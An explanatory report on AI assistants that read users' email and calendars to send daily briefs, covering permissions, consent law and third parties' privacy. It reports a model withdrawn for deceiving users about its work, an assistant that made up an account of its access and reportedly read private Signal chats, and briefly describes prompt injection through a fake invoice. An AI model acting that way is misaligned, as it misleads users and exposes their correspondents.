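# Proactive AI assistants that read personal email and calendars: privacy and accuracy risks of their daily advice

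## What these assistants read and what they send

A proactive AI assistant starts work and contacts its user without waiting for a request. The consumer versions read a person's email and calendar in the background and send a "brief", a short ranked summary of tasks, events and warnings, usually each morning. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all released assistants of this kind between September 2025 and October 2026. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Meta's assistant in about six weeks, and about a quarter use it on any given day, according to Mark Zuckerberg's figures reported in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026).

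The privacy and accuracy problems have the same cause. To tell a user what matters today, the software has to read what everyone has written to that user and then leave most of it out.

### Answering and starting

With an ordinary chatbot, the user chooses what to ask and when, supplies any text the answer needs, and is usually looking at the screen when the answer arrives. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) argues that chatbots should do more than answer questions, because people can only ask about what they know to ask for and the arrangement "always puts the burden on you for the next step".

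A proactive assistant takes over that burden and also chooses the subject. If its morning brief doesn't mention a tax deadline, the user may well conclude that there isn't one, whereas a chatbot doesn't mention the deadline because nobody asked. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output, or its omissions, without the checking that its error rate calls for.

The two kinds of assistant overlap somewhat. Someone who tells a chatbot to send a digest every morning has, in a sense, made a request, but that request specifies little beyond the schedule. On its help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, OpenAI suggests asking for "daily suggestions based on my past chats and emails", which leaves the software to choose what to include. For privacy and accuracy purposes, a chatbot used this way counts as a proactive assistant.

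### The sample inbox

Ana is an invented user. It is Monday morning, and six messages are waiting for her.

1. The hospital has moved her scan from Thursday to Tuesday at 10 a.m. Her calendar still shows Thursday.
2. Her car insurance lapses at midnight, because the card that pays for it has expired.
3. A friend writes that she is pregnant and has told almost nobody.
4. A letter from the tax office, dated three weeks ago, demands a reply within 30 days.
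5. An invoice marked urgent asks for payment. It is a fake.
6. A colleague has set a work meeting for Tuesday at 10 a.m., the new time of the scan.

A good human secretary would tell Ana that the scan is now tomorrow and clashes with the meeting, that she must update her card today, and that she has nine days left to answer the tax office if the 30 days run from the date on the letter. The secretary would also warn her not to pay the invoice, and would probably not put the pregnancy on a list.

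None of this is hard for a person who reads all six messages carefully, but it is harder for a system that processes them one at a time. No single message contains the clash on Tuesday, and the calendar shows that morning as free until the meeting is added. The message with the most alarming label is also the only one that should be treated as suspicious and not acted on.

The friend, the colleague and the hospital clerk are correspondents, meaning people whose messages or details are in Ana's accounts, whether or not they use the assistant themselves. The friend's message shows why correspondents need to be considered separately. Contextual integrity is the view that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. The friend told Ana her news in confidence. A line about it in a brief that appears on Ana's phone during a meeting breaks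 the norms of that setting, even though Ana was entitled to read the message and had agreed to let the assistant read it.

### From connection to action

These assistants work in eight steps: connect, read, extract, remember, rank, write, deliver and act. Products merge some of the steps or run them in a different order, but an error or a leak nearly always starts in one of them.

Ana turns on a connector, the link that lets an assistant read or act in another service such as a mailbox or calendar. Each connector has a scope, the exact permission it holds. For example, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the user chooses whether the assistant may only read email or also send it. TechCabal's *How Google’s Daily Brief works and how to set it up* explains that Google's version depends on two settings, one that gives the assistant access to Gmail and Calendar and another that lets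 it draw on past chats.

The assistant then fetches messages, calendar entries and sometimes files, and passes the text to a language model, the kind of AI that takes in and produces text. The model receives both Ana's mail and the instructions of the company that runs it as text, which creates a weakness that ordinary mail software does not have. In a prompt injection, somebody places words in a message or a web page so that the AI reading it treats them as an instruction. The fake invoice in its simple form has to fool Ana, but a version with a hidden line addressed to her assistant might work without fooling her.

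Next the model extracts the facts for the list: who wants what, by when, for how much, and what has changed since last time. The appointment in the hospital's message has to replace the Thursday one. If the software adds the new appointment without removing the old one, Ana's list shows two scans. The tax letter allows 30 days, of which 21 have passed, so a system that counts from the day the letter reached the inbox will calculate a month instead of the nine days that remain.

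The assistant stores some of what the model extracts in persistent memory, a set of notes that it reuses from one day to the next. This lets Friday's brief mention that Monday's tax letter still has no reply. The notes can also include details about other people, such as the dietary restrictions of the user's friends, which the assistant in Meta's example remembers before it sends dinner invitations. Google Labs' *CC*, the page for an early Google assistant, warns that deleting an email does not automatically remove it from the assistant's memory, and that users must disconnect the service to clear their data fully.

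Then the assistant ranks what it has. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) calls the desired quality "judgment" and describes the task as working out what needs the user, what can wait and when to check first. The assistant can make two kinds of error. A miss is an important item that the brief left out, ranked too low or reported too late. A false alarm is an item that the brief wrongly presents as needing attention. The usual measures of these errors are recall, the share of important items that the brief flags, and precision, the share of flagged items that are important.

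Four of Ana's messages call for action: the scan, the insurance, the tax letter and the meeting. Suppose her brief lists the insurance, the meeting and the fake invoice, which it presents as a bill to pay. It includes two of the four messages, so recall is 50%. Two of its three entries belong there, so precision is 67%. Neither figure shows that the omitted messages were the scan and the tax letter.

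After ranking items, these assistants condense them heavily into a written brief. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* shows a sample brief for what appears to be a café business, with five entries of a line or two each. One says that a job candidate's other offer expires at 6 p.m. and that invitations for the finalists are ready. Another says that a customer has marked up a $410,000 renewal and wants 60 days to pay, and that a summary of the changes is waiting. The brief gives conclusions without the messages behind them, so nothing in it would show the owner that a date was wrong.

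Google's CC emailed its summary. Meta's assistant works through its own app or WhatsApp, and OpenAI's current one works through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. Android Authority's *Gemini's upcoming Daily brief feature looks a lot more polished now* (2026) described pre-launch screens of Google's current product, with sections headed "Top of mind", "FYI" and "Looking ahead", and a daily notification.

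Finally, the assistant may act by drafting a reply, adding an event, filling in a form or making a payment. An approval gate requires it to show the user what it is about to do and wait for consent. In Anthropic's sample, the assistant has filled in a county health permit form, and the $640 fee is paid only after the owner approves it in a payment service called Link.

Mistakes pass to later steps in this chain far more easily than corrections get back to earlier ones. If extraction leaves the scan on Thursday, the ranking step detects no clash, the writing step describes Tuesday as free, and an assistant with permission to answer invitations accepts the meeting. User feedback is the main way to correct these mistakes. TechCabal notes that people can mark each item in Google's brief complete, dismiss it, ask a follow-up question or rate it as helpful or not. These options apply only to items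 that appear, so people can't use them to report the tax letter that was left out.

### The products, September 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse as a preview for its Pro subscribers on 25 September 2025. Each night the system did research based on the user's memory, chats and feedback, and in the morning it showed the results as illustrated cards, most of which disappeared after a day unless the user saved them. Users could also connect Gmail and Google Calendar, but these connections were off by default, so Pulse at first offered personalized reading more than secretarial help. OpenAI acknowledged that it might offer tips for a project the user had already finished.

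Pulse lasted well under a year. In mid-2026 OpenAI gave users 14 days' notice that it was ending Pulse and pointed them to scheduled tasks, which run at times the user sets. The company explained that proactive features work best when they are personal, lead to action and let the user steer, and that people had used tasks heavily once these appeared inside Pulse. The notice has no usage figures for Pulse itself, so outsiders cannot tell how much the decision reflected these reasons rather than weak demand. The new digest was more closely tied to email. OpenAI described it as picking up email signals such as errands, travel, school, bills and appointments.

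On 16 December, Google (2025) introduced CC, an experimental assistant that connected to Gmail, Calendar, Drive and the web. Every morning it sent a "Your Day Ahead" email, with drafts and calendar links where useful. CC could write only to its own user, and it replied to that user privately even if someone added it to a group thread.

Kellen (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini's Daily Brief a Free Feature*, traces Google's mass-market product, Daily Brief, to that experiment. Daily Brief arrived in the Gemini app in May 2026 for paying subscribers in the US. On 8 September Google dropped the fee for US users with personal accounts (Bonggolto, 2026, *Gemini's Daily Brief drops its subscription fee*). The rollout is gradual (Gangwar, 2026, *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users*).

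Meta launched Muse on the same day. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. SiliconANGLE reports that it connects to email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart home apps, among others. Muse runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud, where a second AI system called Sentinel checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet. Most of Muse is free, and according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Zuckerberg plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. This gives Meta a financial interest in suggestions that lead to purchases.

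OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot works on its own cloud computer with a browser, and that plugins link it to over 4,000 apps. A day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that Dots began with Pro subscribers because the feature needs so much computing power. On 2 December, Dots reached the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost, a change that OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced together with an expansion to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI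 agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so that a user can copy one in on a conversation.

Anthropic announced Claude Duet on 21 October 2026 as a research preview for professionals and small business owners. It sends a morning brief, then sends nothing more until something needs the user's attention. Access is by waitlist, and Anthropic has not said what Duet will cost after the preview.

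The table is current as of early December 2026. Its information comes from the companies' own descriptions, except for Duet's checking interval, which comes from Shao, and Muse's age limit, which comes from ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

| Assistant | What it reads | How often it checks | What it may do | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
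| ChatGPT Pulse | Chats, memory and feedback; Gmail and Google Calendar if the user opts in | Once a night | Research and suggest | Nobody now; scheduled tasks took its place |
| Google CC | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, the web | Every morning, and when the user writes to it | Draft emails, prepare calendar links, write to its user only | At launch: adults in the US and Canada, by waitlist, paying subscribers first |
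| Gemini Daily Brief | Gmail, Calendar, Gemini chats | Once a day, in the morning | List priorities, answer follow-up questions | Adults in the US with personal accounts, free of charge |
| Meta Muse | Whatever apps the user connects, including email | Runs continuously | Send email, fill in forms, negotiate, buy; asks before sending or buying | Adults in the US and, by October, Canada; free, with paid plans for heavier use |
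| OpenAI Dots | Whatever apps the user connects | Runs continuously | Work across apps and websites; asks before sensitive actions; buys through a wallet in the US with approval | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers worldwide; on by default for Enterprise |
| Claude Duet | Whatever apps the user connects, from more than 6,000 connectors and plugins | Every few hours, plus a morning brief | Draft, schedule, build documents, pay; checks before acting on the user's behalf | US Pro and Max subscribers, by waitlist |

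How current an assistant's advice is depends partly on how often it checks for new information. Google makes Daily Brief once each morning and offers no setting for the time. Screens that Android Authority saw before the launch indicated that the brief is made after midnight. If the warning about Ana's insurance arrives at 7 a.m. on Monday, a brief made overnight will miss it, and the policy will have lapsed before the next one appears. An assistant that checks every few hours would find the warning the same day. According to Shao, Anthropic does not check more often because each background check uses part of the subscriber's allowance, even on days when the subscriber sends nothing.

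### What users gain

People rarely read all their mail carefully, so the fair comparison for a brief is with what a busy person would have noticed alone. By that standard, even an unreliable assistant can be useful. Ana can read a line about her insurance in five seconds, and if it keeps her from driving uninsured on Tuesday, that outweighs many mornings of dull suggestions.

The companies' examples are mostly of this kind. OpenAI's include a Dot that catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill, and another that notices that a recently bought television now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Google's examples include parents keeping up with school messages and job seekers who need to answer recruiters quickly. Money or opportunities depend on these tasks, but people neglect them because they are tedious, which is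 not an obstacle for software.

In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff describes handing over his data with some trepidation. Muse found an important message he had missed in his inbox and drafted a reply, which he edited with Muse before it went out. Graham Barlow reports in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* that his Dot, an OpenAI product, had already spotted something he had completely overlooked. Isaac Seiler, a student who tried Pulse before its release, had been planning time off during a grant period in Taiwan. The next day's card gave him train information that he thinks he would never have looked for, so it was more than a reminder of something he had forgotten.

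I would not put too much weight on any of these.

Two of these accounts are journalists' early impressions, and OpenAI chose the third for its launch announcement. In all three, users can see what the assistant caught but can't easily see what it missed, so such accounts will tend to make the product look better than it is, even when the people giving them are scrupulous.

They do show that the useful behaviour exists outside the advertisements. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer found Dots highly capable after limited testing. His Dot declined a radio show's request because it conflicted with his schedule. It also helped him fill in a form for an insurance broker by finding the lease and checking city websites and his budget files. Ana could use that kind of help on Monday morning, but an assistant that checked only her calendar would find no conflict with the Tuesday meeting and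 would accept it.

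## How users give access and what they agree to

Suppose Ana connects her Gmail and Google Calendar to an assistant made by another company. Connecting them takes a few taps, and the assistant's access can last for years unless she cancels it.

### The sign-in screen and the tokens

Most assistants connect to a user's email and calendar through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people give one company's software access to their account at another company without sharing their password. Google's developer guide to OAuth describes the steps.

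Before Ana does anything, the assistant's maker registers the software with Google and receives credentials that identify it. When she taps the button to connect, the assistant sends her browser to Google with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes. She signs in on Google's page, so the assistant never handles her password. Google then shows her the permissions on a consent screen. If she accepts at least one, Google sends the assistant a code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token and a refresh token.

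The assistant sends the access token with each request for mail, and Google checks that the request falls within the scopes Ana agreed to. An access token usually lasts an hour. The refresh token lets the assistant get new ones even when Ana is away, so a brief written at five in the morning depends on it.

Users can grant some permissions and refuse others. Google tells developers to check which permissions a user granted and to turn off any feature that needs one the user refused. If an assistant skips this check and writes a schedule without a calendar the user refused to share, days with appointments on that calendar will look free, and the user won't be able to tell why.

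Google also advises developers to request each scope at the moment the user needs it. In Google's example, an app asks for calendar access only after the user presses "Add to Calendar". A proactive assistant has no such moment because it is supposed to find events before Ana thinks to look for them. It therefore tends to request all its scopes on the first day, when she knows least about what it will do.

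### What the scopes open

Google's list of Gmail scopes includes `gmail.readonly`, which lets software view all of a user's messages and settings. A narrower scope, `gmail.metadata`, covers labels and headers, such as the sender, recipient, date and subject line, but not the body of the message. No scope on the list is limited to particular senders or dates, so a user can't share only a hospital's emails or only this week's. `gmail.readonly` also covers years of messages that arrived before the user started using the assistant.

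Google puts both the headers-only scope and the full-read scope in its "restricted" class, which carries the strictest checks. A company that stores or transmits restricted data on its servers must go through a security assessment. Because both scopes are in the same class, developers have little reason to choose the narrower one. Google's less strict classes include some scopes for reading email, but these work only while the user has an add-on running, so software that works overnight can't rely on them.

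Google puts permission to send mail in the middle class, so it treats reading a whole mailbox as more serious than sending from it. Every Gmail scope that lets software manage drafts also lets it send. If a developer promises that an assistant with one of these scopes will only draft, only the assistant's own design stops it from sending.

Google divides Calendar access more finely, into 17 scopes. One lets software view the events on all the user's calendars, and another lets it see only when the user is available. Cronofy, which connects calendars to other software, offers a similarly limited free/busy connection. It would show Ana's Thursday scan as an occupied hour, with no mention of a hospital.

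The assistants also have their own permission settings. Meta told Axios that users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time, and Anthropic says users can choose between giving one-time and permanent access to information. Google's scopes for Gmail are not this specific, so Ana relies on Google to enforce the broader scopes and on the assistant's maker to enforce any narrower limits.

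Some assistants can avoid scopes. Muse and Dots each have a browser, and if a user signs in to a website there, the assistant may be able to do whatever the user can do on that site.

### How access ends and what remains

Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) draws on Google's documentation to list the ways a refresh token can stop working. A token can fail if the user revokes it, if it goes unused for six months, or if it includes Gmail scopes and the user changes the account password. Google also limits how many tokens an account can have.

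The six-month expiry rule for unused tokens doesn't apply to an assistant that checks mail every day. If Ana stops reading her briefs in March but forgets to disconnect the assistant, it keeps using its token to check her mail.

Changing the password is an imprecise way to end an assistant's access. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* confirms that a password change cancels both access tokens and refresh tokens. But the rule that Unified.to cites applies to tokens with Gmail scopes, so a separate calendar connection may well keep working.

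The brief can also be wrong when a connection ends. According to Unified.to, Google's error often doesn't specify why the token failed, and the software should ask the user to reconnect. If the assistant sends a brief without the mail instead, Ana will think she has a quiet morning.

A user who wants to withdraw also has to find the right control. According to OpenAI's help page on app permissions, changing a permission in ChatGPT does not disconnect the app or revoke access already granted. The user has to disconnect the account separately. Memory, data retention and model training have their own controls.

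Disconnecting an account stops the assistant from reading it further but doesn't necessarily delete what the assistant has already taken. If Ana disconnects on Friday, the assistant may still have a note about her scan. Google's CC clears its data when the user disconnects, but according to Google Labs, the briefs it has already emailed stay in the user's Gmail until the user deletes them. Meta lets people disconnect a service and, separately, tell Muse to forget specific things, but its launch announcement doesn't promise that disconnecting a mailbox erases what Muse learned from it.

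### Whether the grant is valid consent

OpenAI released Dots, one of these assistants, in the European Economic Area on 2 December, which made it subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and as easy to withdraw as to give. For data about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects, consent must also be explicit, unless another narrow exception applies.

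Companies don't always need consent. For ordinary mail, an assistant's maker could argue that it has a contract to write Ana's brief and can't do so without reading her messages. That argument doesn't work for health data, which most mailboxes contain. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the stricter rule for sensitive data covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive. Ana's message from the hospital would be enough, so an assistant that fetches her entire mailbox probably needs her explicit consent. Her consent doesn't cover other people's data, such as the news of her friend's pregnancy.

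The OAuth screen does well at obtaining unambiguous consent, because the assistant gets no access until the user actively accepts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the 2019 *Planet49* case that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

Whether people consent freely depends largely on who is asking. If Ana refuses a consumer product, she loses only the use of it. An employee has less choice, and Dots are on by default for OpenAI's Enterprise customers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers it unlikely in most cases that employees' consent to their employers is freely given.

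Informed consent is harder to get. Ana can read an accurate notice that the software will view her messages, but she can't remember ten years of mail, and nobody can tell her in advance what a model will infer from it. A permission screen that doesn't mention health is also a weak basis for explicit consent, so the assistant's own setup would have to mention it plainly.

### Reading everything to find what matters

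The requirement that consent be specific is the hardest to meet. Users must consent to a definite purpose, so that they can judge the use and the company can't quietly widen it later. But when an assistant reads everything to find what matters, the software decides what matters, and therefore how it uses each message. The wording Ana agreed to covers reading the hospital's email and correcting her calendar, which she probably expects. It also covers combining the scan with her pharmacy receipts and suggesting that she review her life insurance, which she may not expect.

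The companies can reasonably reply that users want exactly this service. Someone who hires a secretary to open the post doesn't list which letters to open. Doing so would remove much of the benefit, since the letters people forget about are often the ones that cause trouble. OpenAI's argument for Pulse, that people don't always know what to ask for, applies to permissions too. On this view, the purpose (writing Ana a daily list) is specific enough, and only the material the assistant reads is broad.

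This reply works for the brief but not for other uses of the same mail. Permission to open the post doesn't allow a secretary to build a profile of the household or sell what the letters contain. The GDPR's recitals call for separate consent to separate operations where appropriate. An assistant could meet the requirement by asking for consent to the brief, then asking separately about long-term memory, shopping suggestions or model training, with a real option to refuse each.

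Google's policy for developers who use Gmail and Calendar data, which binds them by contract, expressly allows AI summaries of email. A company that asks for data for one reason and also uses it for another must tell the user about both. Developers may not "future proof" a product by requesting access for features they haven't built yet.

### What the companies promise

The same policy limits what outside companies may do with the Gmail data they obtain and with data derived from it. The table compares the policy with Google Labs' published terms for CC and Meta's launch announcement for Muse.

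| | Google CC | Meta Muse | Outside companies under Google's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | User joins a waitlist; "Smart Settings" must be on | User chooses which apps to connect | User must actively accept before collection begins |
| Model training | None for Google's foundational models | Uses interactions unless the user opts out | Only for a model personal to that user |
| Advertising | Google's general privacy policy applies | Conversations and stored data don't go to Meta's ad systems | Banned |
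| Reading by staff | Google's general privacy policy applies | Launch announcement doesn't cover it | With consent to view specific messages, for security, to obey the law, or in anonymized aggregates |
| Deletion | Disconnecting clears CC's data; old briefs stay in Gmail | User can disconnect a service or tell Muse to forget something | Must honour deletion requests |

Google's policy is in some respects stricter than the assistants' own terms. Meta may train its models on a user's interactions with Muse by default, but if Muse reads Gmail through Google's connector, the policy forbids using that mail, or data derived from it, to train a general model. Because a conversation about a brief will often repeat what the mail said, Meta has to keep that content out of the interactions it uses for such training, and users cannot check that it does.

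According to Google Labs, clicking "Join the waitlist" on CC's sign-up page was enough to acknowledge that CC would access and process the user's Google Workspace data. Users could click it well before CC read any of that data. The page also warned that the privacy notices for Gemini Apps and Workspace Labs, which a user might reasonably have relied on, did not apply.

Terms can differ within one company too. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would use conversations with Meta AI, its general chatbot, as signals for advertising. Muse's terms rule out this use, so someone who uses both products has to remember which one they are using.

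Meta also plans a version of Muse in which only the user holds the encryption key, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta can technically access the data in the current version, regardless of what its rules allow.

### Defaults in court

A user who never opens the settings page in effect accepts the defaults. In November 2025, a Gmail user, Thomas Thele, filed a proposed class action against Google in a federal court in California. The complaint alleged that Google had turned on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet the previous month for people who hadn't asked for it, and left them to find the setting to turn it off. It argued that this violated the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which restricts recording confidential communications without the consent of everyone involved. These are allegations, not findings. Google responded to similar claims online that month, and denied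 changing anyone's settings or using Gmail content to train Gemini.

Even if Google is right about the settings, part of the complaint's concern remains, because a company can attach a more powerful feature to a setting without changing what the user chose. Gmail's "smart features" setting is several years old and also controls features such as automatic inbox sorting. Somebody who left it on to have parcels tracked did not obviously agree to have an AI system summarize their correspondence, and if they turn it off now, they lose the older features too. Google leaves the setting off by default in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan.

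In September 2025, a San Francisco jury ordered Google to pay about $425 million for collecting data about people's use of other companies' apps after they had turned off a tracking setting. Google said it would appeal.

### The columnist's text messages

In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., was messaging his podcast co-host about the new iPhones when Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column. It also offered to do the research and flagged a message from his editor about Monday's deadline. Aten had not asked for the suggestion, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*, and he remembers explicitly refusing Muse access to his messages.

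Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, rejected the claim that Muse had read the messages without consent. The company said Muse needs two settings to read messages, both under the user's control.

In *Muse privacy and trust*, Mac developer Reece (2026) describes testing part of that defence by adding code to his own app to open the database where Apple's Messages app stores texts. The system blocked it, as it does unless the user has granted a permission called Full Disk Access. He then tried to open the database through another program that might already have this permission, which triggered a warning that Aten would have noticed. Reece is fairly confident that Muse doesn't read the database without permission. He adds that Muse's first explanation, that it had read Aten's notifications, was made up, and that it is very hard to reconstruct what happened.

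Two months later, Reuters published findings that make the database test less reassuring. It had obtained internal posts in which Meta staff complained about Muse, including cases where the assistant read chats in the encrypted messaging app Signal and posted bank balances (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*). Reuters also found that Muse could read Signal messages without connecting directly to the app, through notifications on Android phones and permissions on Macs (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions*).

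Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) adds that Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group, helped with the tests. Muse accessed the text without breaking Signal's encryption, because messages have to become readable on the recipient's device, where software with permission to see notifications can see them. iPhones blocked the same requests, and Apple had already restricted the Mac route in a system update. Meta called the examples isolated incidents and repeated that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant.

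Nobody has shown that any of these routes explains Aten's case, and he may have misremembered his choices. But his account and Meta's could both be true. A user can refuse "messages" on the list of apps to connect, then accept "notifications" on another screen without realizing that this can expose much of the same content. Meta could then point to a permission the user granted, while the user could fairly say they had refused access to their messages. Under the GDPR's test, agreeing to notification access in general would be a poor substitute for specific consent to reading private chats.

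Asking the assistant doesn't settle such a dispute, since a language model can make up a reason for what it did. A record of every item the assistant read, and the permission it used to read it, would settle it. Meta promises a "complete audit trail" of everything Muse has done, and this case tests whether that trail includes what Muse reads as well as the actions it takes.

### What the brief could do with less

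Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend the security principle of least privilege for AI systems in general, under which a system gets only the permissions its task requires. Ana could apply it to Monday's inbox by granting access only to email headers and free/busy times.

The assistant would still see each email's sender and subject line. If the insurer's subject line were "Your policy ends tonight", the brief could correctly flag the insurance. Calendar invitations often give the time in the subject line, so the brief might list the Tuesday meeting too. The friend's news would stay private unless she had put it in the subject line. The fake invoice could still look urgent, but any instructions hidden in its body would never reach the model.

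The brief would give Ana a list of messages to open, which is some help, but it would leave out the two facts that matter most. It would show that the hospital had written, but not that the scan was now tomorrow. Her free/busy times would show Thursday as occupied and Tuesday morning as free, so the brief wouldn't reveal the clash. The tax letter would look new, because its date and the 30-day limit are in the text, and the brief wouldn't show that nine days remained.

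Access to event details would restore some of the assistant's usefulness. If it could see "scan, Thursday" in Ana's calendar and a hospital email with the subject line "Change to your appointment", it could, without reading the message itself, tell her to open that email first.

Write permissions are much easier to give up. The assistant could produce the entire brief if it could read all of Ana's mail and events but not change them. She would lose prepared drafts and automatic replies to invitations, but the assistant couldn't accept the Tuesday meeting for her, and if it got the date of the scan wrong, the mistake would stay on a list where she might catch it. For most people that seems a good trade, at least until they know how often their assistant is wrong.

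An assistant could also read only message headers at first and ask the user before opening each message it needs. Gmail has no scope for this, so the token would have to allow the assistant to read all messages, and the user would have to rely on the assistant's maker to enforce the limit. Users who get more requests also approve more of them without thinking, a danger that Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios.

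Ana can set a firmer limit herself. She could open a second mailbox, connect only that mailbox and her calendar to the assistant, and set a Gmail rule that forwards mail from the hospital, the insurer and the tax office. Google would then enforce the limit. The assistant could find the clash and the nine days without ever seeing her friend's message, but it would miss the first message from any sender she hadn't listed.

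## The people whose messages are read

Ana agreed to let an assistant read her mail, but nobody asked the friend, the colleague or the hospital clerk who wrote to her. Researchers call this interdependent privacy, meaning that one person's privacy depends on what other people do with information about that person. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent et al., 2026) describes two ways it arises. Some records are about several people, such as a calendar entry or a contact list. Others are about one person but reveal something about another, as a genetic test does for a patient's relatives. A well-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook to collect data on people who took a survey and on their friends, who had not consented.

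Software can identify relationships from a mailbox without opening any messages. In 2013 a journalist used a tool from the MIT Media Lab to chart the metadata in a Gmail account. The chart, which the public radio station WWNO (2013) published, showed colleagues and college friends as coloured circles and the journalist's mother as a big red one. Limiting Ana's assistant to email headers therefore wouldn't hide the friendship.

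The assistants' design adds to the problem. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one person that came to involve others. They note that the standard format for giving text to a language model has a single role for human input, the "user". When the friend's email enters that format, it becomes material for helping Ana. The format has no separate place for the friend's wishes, so the model can consider them only if it infers them from her words.

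### Contextual integrity

Whether the friend who sent the message has a privacy complaint depends on how privacy is defined. If privacy means secrecy, she gave it up by sending the message. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed judging a flow of information by whether it suits the setting the information came from. A critique of this theory, *the danger of contextual integrity*, accepts that it may now be the dominant account of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. US state laws still rely mainly on giving people notice and a choice.

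Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes social life as made up of settings such as medicine, education, work and friendship, each with norms about who may tell what to whom. Tenants who show a landlord their finances and taxpayers who report their earnings lose no privacy, because those flows of information are appropriate. Someone who repeats the details of a good friend's troubled marriage breaks a norm, even though the friend shared them freely.

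Judging a flow of information requires specifying five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which it moves, which Nissenbaum calls the "transmission principle". For example, the subject may consent, the law may require disclosure, or the recipient may pay for the information or keep it confidential. Changing any of the five creates a different flow, and one has to ask again whether it is justified (*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, 2026).

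Nissenbaum treats a flow of information that breaks an existing norm as a violation only provisionally. She then compares the old practice with the new one by asking whose interests each serves, how well each upholds ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether each helps the setting achieve its purpose. She starts with a presumption in favour of the existing norm, because it probably reflects a settled compromise. She admits that critics may find this naive, since some norms survive only because they suit the powerful.

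Consent is one of many possible terms in this theory, so neither the friend's lack of consent nor Ana's consent is enough to show whether the assistant wronged the friend.

### Three uses of one message

Ana's assistant could do at least three things with her friend's message, and they differ more than they first appear to.

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend writes to Ana | The friend | Ana | In confidence |
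| The assistant reads the message | Ana, through the connector | The assistant and the company that runs it | Ana's permission |
| The assistant reminds Ana to send a gift | The assistant | Ana, and anyone else who can see the reminder | Ana's settings |
| The assistant stores a note about the friend | The assistant | Its persistent memory, on the company's servers | Kept until somebody deletes it |

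The friend is the subject in every row, and the information is always her pregnancy.

When the assistant reads a message, it adds a recipient the friend didn't choose. How much that matters depends on what the company does with the message, which the five parameters don't fully capture. If the software checks the message for deadlines, finds none and discards the text, it is hard to say what the friend has lost. If the company also learns from the message or lets staff see it, she has lost a good deal, even though the sender and the first recipient are the same. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) includes the purposes of a use among the things to weigh.

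The gift reminder tells nobody new about the friend's news if only Ana can see it, though it may seem the most intrusive of the three because it shows her that software has understood the news. The risk is greater when other people can see the reminder. *Capable but Careless* (2026) includes instructions for assistants which warn that everyone invited to a calendar event can see its description, and that a shop keeps a record of each order. If "Buy baby present" appeared in a calendar that Ana shares with her colleagues, it would break her friend's confidence.

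The stored note causes the most difficulty. The friend's email said that she had told almost nobody, but a note reading "pregnant, due in June" leaves that out. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes the harm as information moving from one setting into another where different norms apply, and argues that privacy depends partly on whether that move was legitimate, even when the original access was. It recommends that systems store each piece of information with its limits, and not retrieve notes merely because they match the topic. Without such limits, an assistant asked to help with a dinner guest list might bring up the pregnancy because it is relevant to the wine order.

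Notes also go out of date. If the friend miscarries and tells Ana by phone, the assistant will have no record of it and may still suggest a baby present in June.

Nissenbaum's last test, the purpose of the setting, also counts against the note. In her medical example, patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people lie to their doctors or stay away. Privacy lapses do less damage to friendship than to medicine, but people tell friends difficult news early because they want support, and they might well say less if they expected a company to store it.

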